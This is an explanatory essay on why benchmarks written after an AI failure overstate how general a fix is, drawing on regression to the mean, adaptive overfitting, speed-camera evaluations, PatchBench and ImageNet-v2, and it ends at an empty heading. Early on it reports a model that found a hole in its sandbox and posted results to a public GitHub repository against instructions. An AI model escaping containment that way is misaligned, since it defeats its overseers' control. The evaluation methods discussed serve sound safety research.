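# Why benchmarks built after a failure is noticed overstate how general a fix is

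## What is measured when a test is written after a failure

A post-failure benchmark is a set of test items that developers write or collect to measure a failure they have noticed in an AI system. They then make a fix, which can be any change meant to remove the failure, such as retraining, new training data, a reworded prompt, or a filter on the output. Then they run the items again and report the better score. That score tends to overstate how widely the fix works. Statisticians and medical researchers knew most of the reasons for this long before people began testing chatbots.

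Writing tests after failures is common, and experienced engineers recommend it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures and to turn users' complaints into test cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, was told to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to keep it off outside networks) and posted them to a public GitHub repository. The company's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model further, added a monitor that follows a whole run, and then restored limited access. It reports that improving on the new evaluations led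 to safer behaviour in production. This is evidence that results on such tests can track behaviour in real use, but OpenAI gives no figures, and it changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls together, so an outsider cannot tell how well the evaluations alone predicted the result.

### An invented example

A travel company's booking assistant is a language model that answers customers' questions. A customer asks whether she can get a refund on a non-refundable ticket after a death in the family, and the assistant promises one, against company policy. The engineers write similar questions, all about tickets that the company does not refund. They ask the assistant each question once and throw out many of those it answers correctly. They keep 100 questions, including 50 that it got wrong.

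Next they add a paragraph on refunds to the assistant's standing instructions, run the 100 questions, read the wrong answers, reword the paragraph and run the questions again. After eight rounds the assistant gets 5 wrong, and the company announces that it has cut the error by 90%.

The announcement could mean any of three things:

- The reported case is fixed. A customer who asks that question now gets a correct answer.
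- Cases with the same cause are fixed. If the assistant went wrong because it fills gaps in its instructions with plausible policy, it should also have stopped inventing baggage allowances.
- The system now behaves well across the target population, that is, all the situations in which the company claims that the fix works. For the booking assistant, suppose these are all conversations about what the company's rules allow: refunds, baggage, name changes and missed connections, in several languages, some of them twenty messages long.

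The claim about causes depends on a diagnosis, and a failing test can lead to the wrong one. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of language models that repair software bugs, attributes 44% of the failed repairs to a mistaken diagnosis. In one of them, the name of the failing test pointed to an unclosed input, and the model tried to fix the input when the output needed fixing.

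A fix can also work for the case it targets while the wider problem continues. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) kept a six-week log of failures in a personal repository that AI coding agents edited every day. Out-of-date documentation was the most common failure, and each new automatic check targeted one form of it. A different form appeared within one to nine days, first stale counts of skills and scripts, then references to scripts that no longer existed under those names. The log covers one person's repository, so it shows only that this can happen. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz (blogging as thezvi) says of the OpenAI case that repeated testing and repair can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but is dangerous if they use it to patch the marginal issue over and over. A narrow fix is sometimes enough, though.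 In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say that training directly on the kind of case the test uses is sensible for a problem like one specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training), but warn that for a broad failure it may "narrowly fix the symptom".

### True gain and apparent gain

Write $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the failure rates over the target population before and after the fix, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ for the failure rates on the benchmark. The true gain is $p_0 - p_1$. The apparent gain, which is the one that developers report, is $b_0 - b_1$. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

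$$(b_0 - b_1) - (p_0 - p_1) = (b_0 - p_0) + (p_1 - b_1).$$

So the apparent gain can be too large because the benchmark overstates the old system's error rate in general use, understates the new system's, or both. Suppose the booking assistant erred in 20% of all conversations about its rules before the fix and 14% after it. The true gain is 6 points, but the apparent gain is 45. The 39-point difference arises because the benchmark overstated the error rate before the fix by 30 points and understated the rate after it by 9.

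Part of that 30 is expected, because a set of hard questions starts with a high failure rate, which can fall by more points. It is fairer to compare the proportion of failures removed, but that differs too. The fix removed 90% of the failures on the benchmark and 30% of those in the population.

Both gains need a baseline, which is the unfixed system's failure rate on the same items, measured in the same way as the fixed system's. Without one, a developer can credit a fix with preventing a failure that would not have happened anyway. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures, three times with their fixes and three times without. The agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the failure did not occur even without the fix. A developer who replayed only the fixed version would have counted four successes, but the comparison supports only one. OpenAI similarly cautions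 that its own replays may not repeat the original misbehaviour, because the model's actions vary and the reconstruction of the environment is imperfect.

### Sampling noise and confidence intervals

The engineers would have counted a somewhat different number of errors if they had collected a different 100 questions in the same way, or asked the assistant the same 100 on another day. This variation is sampling noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If the assistant gets a share $s$ of $n$ independent pass-or-fail questions wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of the noise, is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $s$. If someone repeated the sampling many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the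 intervals would contain the population's error rate.

For 5 errors in 100, the interval runs from roughly 1% to 9%. To measure the change, Miller recommends taking the difference question by question, since both versions of the assistant answered the same questions. If 47 answers went from wrong to right and 2 went from right to wrong, the error rate drops by 45 points, with an interval of about 34 to 56.

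The true gain of 6 points lies far outside that interval, even though the interval was calculated correctly. The interval accounts only for random variation in which questions were drawn from the source, and here the source was refund questions that the assistant had tended to get wrong. Four times as many questions from the same source would halve the interval's width but leave its centre about where it is.

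The interval may be too narrow even as a measure of chance variation, because items written after a failure are often variations on a single incident and so are not independent draws. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times larger. Many developers publish no interval. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

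Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that a confidence interval's guarantee holds only if the analyst chose the procedure without examining the data. This further condition matters a good deal for tests that developers write after a failure.

### Training, validation and held-out data

Machine-learning developers try to meet that condition by keeping data for different uses separate. They use training data to shape the system, a validation set to choose among candidate fixes, and a held-out test set that influenced neither the fix nor the choice. The score on the held-out set is a fair estimate for the kind of case it contains because, as Dwork and colleagues explain, the system is independent of that set. They add that in practice developers usually use such a set more than once.

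Whether data are held out depends on how they have been used. The travel company's 100 questions were a held-out test on the first day. They served as training data when the engineers read the wrong answers and reworded the paragraph to correct them, and as validation data when the engineers kept the wording that scored best. After that, the company no longer had a held-out test. It could make one by collecting new refund questions and not using them until the fix was final. That would give it an unbiased estimate of how well the fix works on refund questions, but not on baggage questions.

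### Four sources of overstatement

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to give a less extreme one when measured again, even if nothing has changed. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts that Francis Galton described it over a century ago, after finding that tall parents have children who are on average shorter than they are. It also affects pain trials, because they enrol people whose pain is high at the time. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* that such patients may report improvement later even without treatment. The booking assistant's answers vary from one run to the next, so some of its 50 errors were bad luck, and it would have answered those questions correctly on a second try with the old instructions. Running the unfixed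 assistant again on the chosen questions measures this effect, but adding more questions chosen in the same way does not. How far the score moves depends on how much the answers vary between runs.

Adaptive overfitting is the gap between test score and true performance that arises when earlier test results guide later changes. By the eighth round, the refund paragraph contains phrases that were kept because they happened to work well on those 100 questions. Adding more items does help here, since a phrase that works by chance has less effect on the score of a larger set, but further rounds of tuning wear away the benefit.

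Somebody also has to decide whether "you may be eligible for a refund" counts as a false promise. A defensible decision like this, about data, metric, grader or threshold, is a forking analysis choice if it would have been different had the results looked different. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, stress that a single analysis can cause the problem if its details depended on the data, so it can arise even if the engineers never try several scoring rules and keep the best. They also say that the problem is not a huge one where real differences and samples are large and measurement error is small. Adding test items therefore reduces the problem for choices that benefit from noise, but not for a choice between two rules that count different things.

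A benchmark with narrow coverage represents only part of the target population. None of the 100 questions concerns baggage or a ticket that the company does refund, so an assistant that denied every refund would get a perfect score. The same problem occurs in software repair. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* reports that 24% of the failed repairs passed every test supplied but were still wrong. One of them had deleted code that matters only when a certain file already exists, and no test created that file. Adding more items of the same kind does not fix this. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from readily accessible data, and they argue that a small, well-sampled set can be more valid than a large one.

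Regression to the mean, adaptive overfitting and forking analysis choices are all selection effects, because they arise when somebody chooses items, scores or analyses by looking at results. Narrow coverage can arise without anybody looking at a result. In principle it can hide a gain as well as inflate one, but inflation is more likely when the fix was aimed at the part the test covers.

### Checking that a known failure is gone

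A test built from a failure is the right way to check that the reported case is fixed. A broad random sample would be a poor way to check, since it might contain no such case. Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which start with a low pass rate and give a team something to improve, from regression evaluations, which check that a system still handles what it used to handle and should have a pass rate near 100%. A capability evaluation can become a regression evaluation once the system does well on it. Choosing items because the system once failed them, or working on the system until it passes, does not make a regression test flawed.

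Anthropic notes that early changes to an agent often have large effects, so a few dozen tasks are enough to detect them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi saw the old failure come back without its fix in only one replay, and there an automatic check written for that exact failure stopped it in every run. The travel company has good reason to run its 100 questions after each update of the assistant. If the count of wrong answers went from 5 to 30, the engineers should hold back the update, even though the questions don't test how the assistant handles baggage.

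## Test items chosen because a model had just failed them

Some of the booking assistant's 50 recorded errors happened by chance, so its score on those 50 questions would improve on a second run even with the old instructions. The size of the improvement depends on how the risk of failure varies from one question to the next.

### The failure rate on a retest

Write $p_i$ for the probability that the unfixed model fails item $i$ on any one run. The average over all the candidate items is $E[p]$. If the candidates are a fair sample of the target population, this equals the failure rate $p_0$ of the previous section. The developers run every candidate once and keep those that fail, so they keep item $i$ with probability $p_i$. If a second run is independent of the first, the probability that they keep the item and the model then fails it again is $p_i^2$. Dividing the expected number of second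 failures by the expected number of items kept gives

$$\text{retest failure rate} = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = E[p] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{E[p]},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(p)$, the variance, measures how much $p$ differs between items. If every item has the same $p$, the variance is zero and the retest rate drops all the way to the population average, because the selection picked out nothing but bad luck. If the model always fails some items and never fails the others, the retest rate is 100% and there is no regression to the mean.

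Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts. The model fails 900 of them 5% of the time and the other 100, which are harder, 60% of the time. One run produces about 45 failures on the easy prompts and 60 on the hard ones, or 105 total. If the unchanged model runs on those 105 prompts again, it fails about 2 of the easy ones and 36 of the hard ones, or 36% of the set. The developer kept only failures, so the recorded failure rate was 100%, and a useless fix appears to cut it to 36%. A fix that halves every prompt's failure rate leaves 18%, so it appears to cut failures by 82% when it cut them by 50%.

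Mixing in items that the model got right doesn't cancel the effect. The booking benchmark held 50 questions that the assistant had failed and 50 that it had passed. If its questions varied in difficulty as these 1,000 prompts do, the unchanged assistant would fail about 18 of the first 50 and about 4 of the second 50 on a second run, so the error count would drop from 50 to about 22 without any fix.

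A stricter entry rule only partly helps. If the developer keeps only prompts that the model fails twice in a row, about 38 of the 1,000 qualify, and the model fails 57% of those on a third run. Requiring three failures in a row raises the figure to 60%, the failure rate for the hard prompts. Requiring more failures doesn't raise it further, so the recorded failure rate of 100% remains an overstatement.

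The formula also explains why some failures seem to disappear on their own, as most did when Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed old failures without their fixes. A failure with a low $p$ can appear in the log once and then not recur for a long time. Choosing the best-scoring of many candidate fixes distorts the "after" score in the same way that choosing failed items distorts the "before" score.

### Speed cameras at sites with recent crashes

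Road engineers have measured this effect on a large scale. Between 2000 and 2004, a British programme allowed local partnerships of police, highway authorities and courts to pay for speed cameras out of fines. To qualify for a camera, a stretch of road needed minimum numbers of recent injury collisions and of people killed or seriously injured. Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues compared the sites before and after cameras were installed in the official four-year evaluation, *The national safety camera programme* (2005). After allowing for the long-term national trend, they found 22% fewer injury collisions and 42% fewer people killed or seriously injured. They said these figures did not allow for regression to the mean.

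The omission matters because of how the partnerships chose the sites. In *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, a review for the motoring charity the RAC Foundation, Allsop (2010) points out that the years used to select a site often overlapped with its "before" period. A site with ordinary risk could qualify for a camera after three unlucky years, and those years then served as its baseline.

Linda Mountain and Mike Maher, two specialists in accident statistics, estimated the size of the effect in an appendix to the evaluation. They used the empirical Bayes method, which combines a site's own record with what is normal for similar sites. Maher (2013), in *Statistical Advice*, a report for the Scottish government's transport agency, sets out the calculation. A statistical model, fitted to roads unconnected with the cameras, predicts the number of accidents $\mu$ for a road with that much traffic,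 that length and that many side junctions. If $X$ is the number that the site actually had, the estimate of its underlying level is

$$m = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)X, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+\mu/K}.$$

The constant $K$ describes how closely similar roads cluster around the model's prediction. The more closely they cluster, the more weight the prediction gets. The site's own count gets more weight when $\mu$ is large, since chance matters less in a large count.

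In Maher's example, a rural site had 8 injury accidents in three years, and the model predicted 6.12. With $K = 1.92$, the weight $\alpha$ is 0.24 and $m$ is 7.55. After adjusting for the national trend and a longer "after" period, he expects 16.5 accidents without a camera. The site had 10, which is 39.5% fewer. Using the raw count of 8 would have given a reduction of 43%, so the correction is small at this site. But if the model had predicted only 3 accidents, the same arithmetic would put $m$ at about 6 and the reduction at about 25%.

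The retest rate for a benchmark is the same kind of estimate. If $p$ is the probability that the model fails a candidate item, then $E[p^2]/E[p]$, with expectations taken over all candidates, is the average failure probability of an item the model has failed once.

At the sites that Mountain and Maher could analyse, fatal and serious collisions fell by 54%. Maher attributes 10 percentage points of this to the national trend, 34 to regression to the mean and 10 to the cameras. Regression to the mean accounted for nearly two thirds of the fall. On these figures, the cameras reduced collisions by about 18%, from the 56 per 100 baseline collisions that would have occurred without them to 46. Maher's own estimate of their effect on deaths and serious injuries is a 19% reduction, compared with 50% if one ignores regression to the mean.

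The correction was larger for severe collisions than for injury collisions in general. Allsop reports that at mobile camera sites, the estimated effect on fatal and serious collisions dropped from 51.6% to 17.6% once the analysis allowed for regression to the mean, while the effect on all injury collisions dropped only from 26.0% to 19.4%. Severe collisions are rarer, so a site's record of them depends more on chance. The same should hold for rare and severe AI failures, which are often the ones that prompt a developer to write a benchmark.

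Allsop doubts that the estimate is right for the whole programme. It covers 216 urban sites out of more than 4,000, and two thirds of the fixed cameras at those sites were in Staffordshire, a county with unusually poor results. He also objects more generally to the comparison group, and quotes another analyst who would allow for regression to the mean if given an appropriate mean. The model describes ordinary roads with speed limits of 30 or 40 miles an hour, but engineers and police officers chose the camera sites partly for a history of speed-related crashes. The normal level of crashes on such roads is probably higher than the model predicts. If so, regression to the mean explains less of the fall in crashes than the appendix estimates, and the cameras explain more.

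Allsop also checked the effect without a model. Several partnerships gave him figures for the three years before the baseline period, when they had recorded 757 serious casualties or collisions. If the number had followed the national trend, there would have been about 681 in the baseline years. There were 910, about a third more. Weighing all the evidence, he judges that fixed urban cameras cut deaths and serious injuries by 35 to 40%, compared with an uncorrected estimate of 46.8%, and that mobile urban cameras cut them by 15 to 30%, compared with 34.9%.

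Regression to the mean can also be a minor part of an improvement. For *The Evaluation of Mobile Road Safety Cameras in North Yorkshire* (2017), researchers at Newcastle University analysed 22 sites where casualties had fallen from 46 to 33. They attributed 4.5 of the 13 fewer casualties to regression to the mean, 0.5 to trend and 8 to the cameras. The right discount for a raw before-and-after figure depends on how the sites were chosen and how noisy the counts are, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

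### Test sets filtered against one model

Researchers who build language benchmarks have often selected hard items by discarding items that are easy for an existing model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how such filtering affects comparisons between models. They used four English test sets, of which two test whether one sentence follows from another and two are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They filtered each set with an algorithm called AFLite, which uses one model's internal representation of each example. In each round, AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data and removes the examples that most of them get right. The researchers repeated the process with 18 models as the filter, then tested all 18 on every filtered set.

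Filtering made the tests much harder for every model. On one of the sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, which is not far above guessing. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, most of all on the two sentence tests. On the common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the scores may be so close that a few answers change the ranking.

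Models related to the filter faced an additional penalty. Developers usually make a language model in two stages, a long general pretraining and then a shorter fine-tuning for a particular task. The tested models and the filtering models went through separate fine-tuning, but some pairs started from the same pretrained model. In those pairs, no tested model rose in the ranking, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places. Some of the difficulty of the filtered items was therefore specific to the model that had selected them.

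The same thing seemed to happen when people wrote the hard items. For the ANLI test set, crowdworkers wrote examples to fool a particular model, which was RoBERTa-Large in two of the three rounds. On items from those two rounds, most models scored at chance and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from these results because they could examine only two target models. All their models are also small and old by present standards, and most classify text but do not generate it.

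Phang and colleagues advise against using the model that filtered a test set to judge how difficult the set is. This advice always applies to a benchmark built after a failure, because its items were chosen using the same model whose "before" score is reported. A developer who follows the advice can't use that score as evidence of how serious the problem was.

In the same study, five people had labelled each item of the sentence tests, and the stronger the filtering model was, the less they agreed about the items that survived. Some of these items may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. A search for failures picks up grading mistakes along with real failures, and running the model again does not remove the mistakes, because the labels are still wrong.

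### PatchBench

A more recent benchmark, *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), can show how far a model's record of failure depends on the exact wording of the prompts. It collects cases in which a model gave a useful answer to a harmful request that it should have refused. The researchers wanted targets for testing repairs, so they looked for the most serious failures. They began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections and removed duplicates and unclear items, which left 15,314. They put these to eight open models, which gave 122,512 answers. WildGuard, an automatic classifier, flagged 6,380 of the answers as harmful and responsive. A language model then compared random pairs of these to rank them by how much harm each could do. The researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept the worst 50, or 400 in all. Each item was therefore chosen because a particular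 model had failed it and the failure was among that model's most serious.

Each failure was expanded into 29 related prompts. Nineteen make the same harmful request in other words, in French or Spanish, or with changed punctuation, capitalization or spelling. The other ten are harmless. Five of these copy the structure of the original request but have an innocent purpose, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent question. A good fix makes the model refuse the harmful prompts and still answer the harmless ones.

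The repairs they tested are forms of activation steering, which adds a pattern of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs, to push it towards refusing. AST adds the same pattern for every prompt, CAST adds it only when the prompt resembles known harmful ones, and AlphaSteer and AdaSteer adjust the pattern or its strength to suit the prompt. Canesse and colleagues also ran the same prompts on the unpatched models as a baseline. The table below gives averages over the four models in the main experiment. The harmful column includes each model's original 50 prompts and their variants.

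| Repair | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% |

The unpatched models had answered every one of the original prompts, yet they refused 18% to 40% of this harmful set, depending on the model. If they again refused none of the originals, they refused about 19% to 42% of the variants. A developer who used the selection run as the baseline would conclude that AlphaSteer raised refusals from zero to 80%. Against the measured baseline, the gain is 49 points. This is still large, so the repair carried over to prompts that differ slightly from the recorded failures.

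Regression to the mean may not explain all of the 30%. A paraphrase may state a harmful purpose more plainly than the original, which would make it easier to refuse. Changing the model that wrote the variants made little difference, though. The unpatched models refused 27.0% of the variants when GPT-4o wrote them instead of Mistral Large.

The ranking of the repairs changes when the harmless prompts are included. AST is the best of the four on harmful prompts alone, but it made one model, Gemma 4B, refuse more than 70% of the harmless prompts, nearly all of which it had answered before. A general test of ability can miss such damage. CAST lowered Llama 8B's score by only 0.07 points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, but by 26.3 points on the harmless prompts.

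The scores are weaker evidence about requests of other kinds. Canesse and colleagues tuned each repair on separate prompts, but these were of the same kinds as the test prompts: recorded failures, harmful variants and both sorts of harmless neighbour. The results therefore show how well a repair handles new examples of the kinds it was tuned for. The researchers say that the benchmark does not certify broad robustness.

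### Deterministic answers

Canesse and colleagues ran their models with greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The same prompt therefore produces the same answer every time. The researchers chose this method so they could attribute each failure to the combination of model and prompt rather than to random sampling.

Greedy decoding does remove that kind of chance. Every $p_i$ becomes either 0 or 1, and the formula then gives a retest rate of 100%. But a fix changes the model, so the retest is run on a different model from the one that failed. Suppose that at the start of its answer a model gives 51% probability to a word that leads to a harmful reply and 49% to a word that opens a refusal. Under greedy decoding it gives the harmful reply every time. Almost any further training will shift those two numbers a little, even if it has nothing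 to do with harmful requests. If just over one percentage point moves from the first word to the second, the model will refuse every time.

The formula applies here too. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a model trained by a given procedure fails item $i$ under greedy decoding, when some details of the training, such as the order of the examples, are left to chance. Suppose the developers keep the items that one such model fails. A second model, trained separately by the same procedure and without any fix, will fail a share $E[q^2]/E[q]$ of them, which is again 36% with the numbers from the earlier example. The original model will fail 100% of them every time the developers rerun it, so the rerun would seem to confirm that the new training had removed 64% of the failures.

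That calculation assumes two separately trained models. Developers usually make a fix by training the failing model a little further, and the new version keeps many of the old one's quirks. The rankings that Phang and colleagues measured support this, since models that shared a pretrained base shared weak points even after separate fine-tuning. The spontaneous improvement should therefore be smaller after light fine-tuning than after training from scratch. Neither Phang and colleagues nor Canesse and colleagues retrained a model without a fix to see which failures would disappear, so their results don't show how much smaller.

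### Remeasuring the baseline

When a model's answers vary from run to run, a developer can easily remedy the problem by using the first run only to choose the items, discarding its score, and running both the old and new versions again on those items. Road engineers have done the equivalent where there was a delay between choosing a site and treating it. Maher describes a study of 906 treated sites with a gap of at least six months. The treatments appeared to cut accidents by 43% compared with the years used for selection, but cut them by 23% compared with the gap. Maher notes that such gaps are rare on the roads, but a developer can create one by running the old model again. Where no gap exists, an analyst can use data from before the selection period as the baseline. According to the website Understanding Uncertainty, an RAC Foundation report on speed cameras essentially ignored the three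 years before each installation.

Even after a fresh run on the same items, the benchmark still contains too many hard ones. To correct that, the developer has to collect new prompts from the original source, keep all of them whether or not the model fails, and test both versions of the model on them. The next table shows the three possible baselines for the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example. The last column shows the results for a hypothetical fix that lowers the failure rate on the hard prompts from 60% to 6% and does nothing for the easy ones.

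| Baseline | Apparent cut, useless fix | Apparent cut, fix that halves every $p$ | Apparent cut, fix for hard prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run that selected the items (100% failures) | 64% | 82% | 94% |
| Old model rerun on the same items (36%) | 0% | 50% | 85% |
| Old model on new, unfiltered prompts (10.5%) | 0% | 50% | 51% |

Rerunning the old model on the benchmark gives an accurate estimate of a fix's effect if the fix does nothing or helps equally on all prompts. It still overstates how much a fix helps in general if the fix works mainly on the kind of prompt that got into the benchmark, and a fix developed from those prompts is likely to work that way. Using new prompts also requires care, because a set collected by the original method can be harder than the original set, as happened with ImageNet-v2, a rebuilt version of a well-known image-recognition test.

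When the answers are deterministic, rerunning the old model on the same wording only reproduces its earlier answers. Rewording the prompts helps if both the old and fixed models get the new wording, as in PatchBench. A more direct check is to train a control from the same failing model, with the same number of steps and amount of data, but with ordinary examples in place of those aimed at the failure. The effect of the fix is then the control's failure rate on the benchmark minus the fixed model's. Training several controls with different random seeds would show how much the control's failure rate varies by chance.

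Similar controls suit other fixes. The travel company could replace its new paragraph on refunds with one of equal length about seat selection and see how many of the 50 errors remain. For activation steering, a developer could add a random pattern of the same strength. Road researchers compare roads that have cameras with other roads, because they can't rebuild a road without its camera. *Speed cameras deliver 'significant reduction in road traffic accidents'* (Road Safety GB, 2017) reports that a team led by Dan Graham at Imperial College London compared 771 camera sites with 4,787 randomly sampled points on the road network and estimated that cameras cut collisions by 30% on average. The team needed elaborate statistical adjustment because camera sites differ from random points in many ways. A developer who trains the control from the same starting model avoids most of that difficulty.

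New, unfiltered prompts also avoid bias from a model's quirks, since no model's failures determined which prompts were included. But if a failure occurs once in 10,000 prompts, a developer would have to run about a million to see 100 failures, and would need a reliable way to grade all the responses. For failures that rare, testing on the old items with a retrained control may be the only practical comparison, and its result applies to items like those in the benchmark.

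## ImageNet, Kaggle and newer test sets: how much overfitting reuse has caused

Remeasuring the baseline corrects the "before" score, but the "after" score may still be inflated if developers reached it by repeatedly testing on the same items.

This is adaptive overfitting. Each time the travel company's engineers keep a rewording because the score on their 100 questions went up, they also keep whatever luck contributed to the rise, and the next round builds on it. In theory the overstatement can become very large, but researchers who have looked for it on heavily used test sets have mostly found little.

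### The worst case

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, compare two situations. In the easier one, developers finish $k$ systems before anyone looks at the test, then run all of them on $n$ items drawn at random from the target population. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of random draws can stray from its true value, then gives

$$\Pr(\text{at least one of the } k \text{ scores is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

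Suppose the test has 2,000 items and the developers accept a 5% chance that the error exceeds the margin. The formula gives a margin of 3.0 percentage points for one system, 5.0 points for 500 systems and 6.6 points for a million. The margin grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, so it widens slowly as developers test more systems.

The formula no longer applies if the design of a system depends on earlier scores. The error can then grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt prove this with an attack on a competition leaderboard that needs no knowledge of the subject. A slightly stronger variant, on a test of 2,000 yes/no questions, goes like this:

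1. Write 500 sets of random answers without reading the questions.
2. Submit each set and note its score.
3. If a set scores below half, reverse all its answers, so that 49% becomes 51%.
4. For each question, take the answer that most of the 500 sets now give, and submit the result.

Random answer sets score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 1.1 points. After step 3, every set scores at least half, and the average is 50.9%. On any one question, an average of 254.5 of the 500 sets are therefore right, with a standard deviation of about 11. The majority answer is correct when more than 250 sets are right, which happens about 65% of the time. In general, the majority answer's expected score is about $\Phi(\sqrt{2k/(\pi n)})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution less than $z$ standard deviations above the mean.

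The combined answers score 65% on this test but would score 50% on any other, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. In Blum and Hardt's version, the attacker discards the sets that score below half. This wastes some information, so the combined answers score about 61%.

Only the last of these 501 submissions depended on earlier scores. If the attacker had picked the best of the 500 random sets, that set would have scored about 53%, well inside the 5-point margin for systems fixed in advance. Pooling the 500 scores to make the last submission produced an error of 15 points.

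Reporting scores with fewer digits doesn't help much. Blum and Hardt show that the attack still works, with an error of the same order, when each reported score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 2 points here. Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places at the time. In a simulation with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score, the attack pushed that score well away from chance, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed close to half.

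Ordinary developers don't submit random answers. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) points out that bounds of this kind must hold even against an analyst who is trying to overfit, so one would expect them to be extremely pessimistic about normal work. Finding out how pessimistic they are requires comparing scores on a test that researchers have used for years with scores on fresh data.

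### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. For almost a decade, researchers developed image classifiers by checking them against the same 50,000 validation images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original instructions for picking images that matched a category. Then they ran dozens of existing classifiers on the new images. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a test with much smaller images.

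Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts. Write $L_S$ for a model's error rate on the old test set and $L_D$ for its rate on the whole population from which that set came, and $L_{S'}$ and $L_{D'}$ for the same two rates with the new set. Then

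$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of adapting models to the old test set, the second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is sampling noise in the new set. With 10,000 images, noise accounts for at most about 1 point. Separating the first two effects requires comparing a series of models. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning had caused the drop, their accuracy should have dropped the most.

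The ranking of the models hardly changed between the old and new tests. AlexNet, an influential early network, was 64th on both ImageNet tests, and the model that was first on the old one came third on the new one. Each additional point of accuracy on the corresponding old test went with about 1.1 more points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 more on the new CIFAR-10 test. Strong adaptive overfitting should have made these figures less than 1.

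A harder test would produce a figure of 1.7 even if good models had not overfitted less than bad ones. A model that scores 86% has more items near the edge of its ability than one that scores 98%, so it loses more accuracy when the test gets harder. Recht and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill. If one test is harder than another but just as varied, every accuracy should drop by the same amount once converted to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The published CIFAR-10 scores fit this closely. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and a much weaker one from 85.6% to 73.1%, a shift of about 0.45 in both cases. On ImageNet the shift is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for the top model, so the newest models may have overfitted by an extra percentage point or two, but no more.

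This comparison would miss overfitting that affected every model equally. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and add that detecting it would probably take a new test set drawn at random from exactly the same source as the old one, which they didn't have.

They did show how much depends on small choices in collecting the images. Several workers looked at each candidate image, and the share who accepted it as an example of its category is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues made three test sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled:

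| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy differs by 14 points between the top and bottom rows, which is about as much as it varies among nearly all the neural networks tested. The headline drop comes from the top row because that test set's average frequency was closest to the old validation images' average of 0.71.

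### Matching on a noisy measurement

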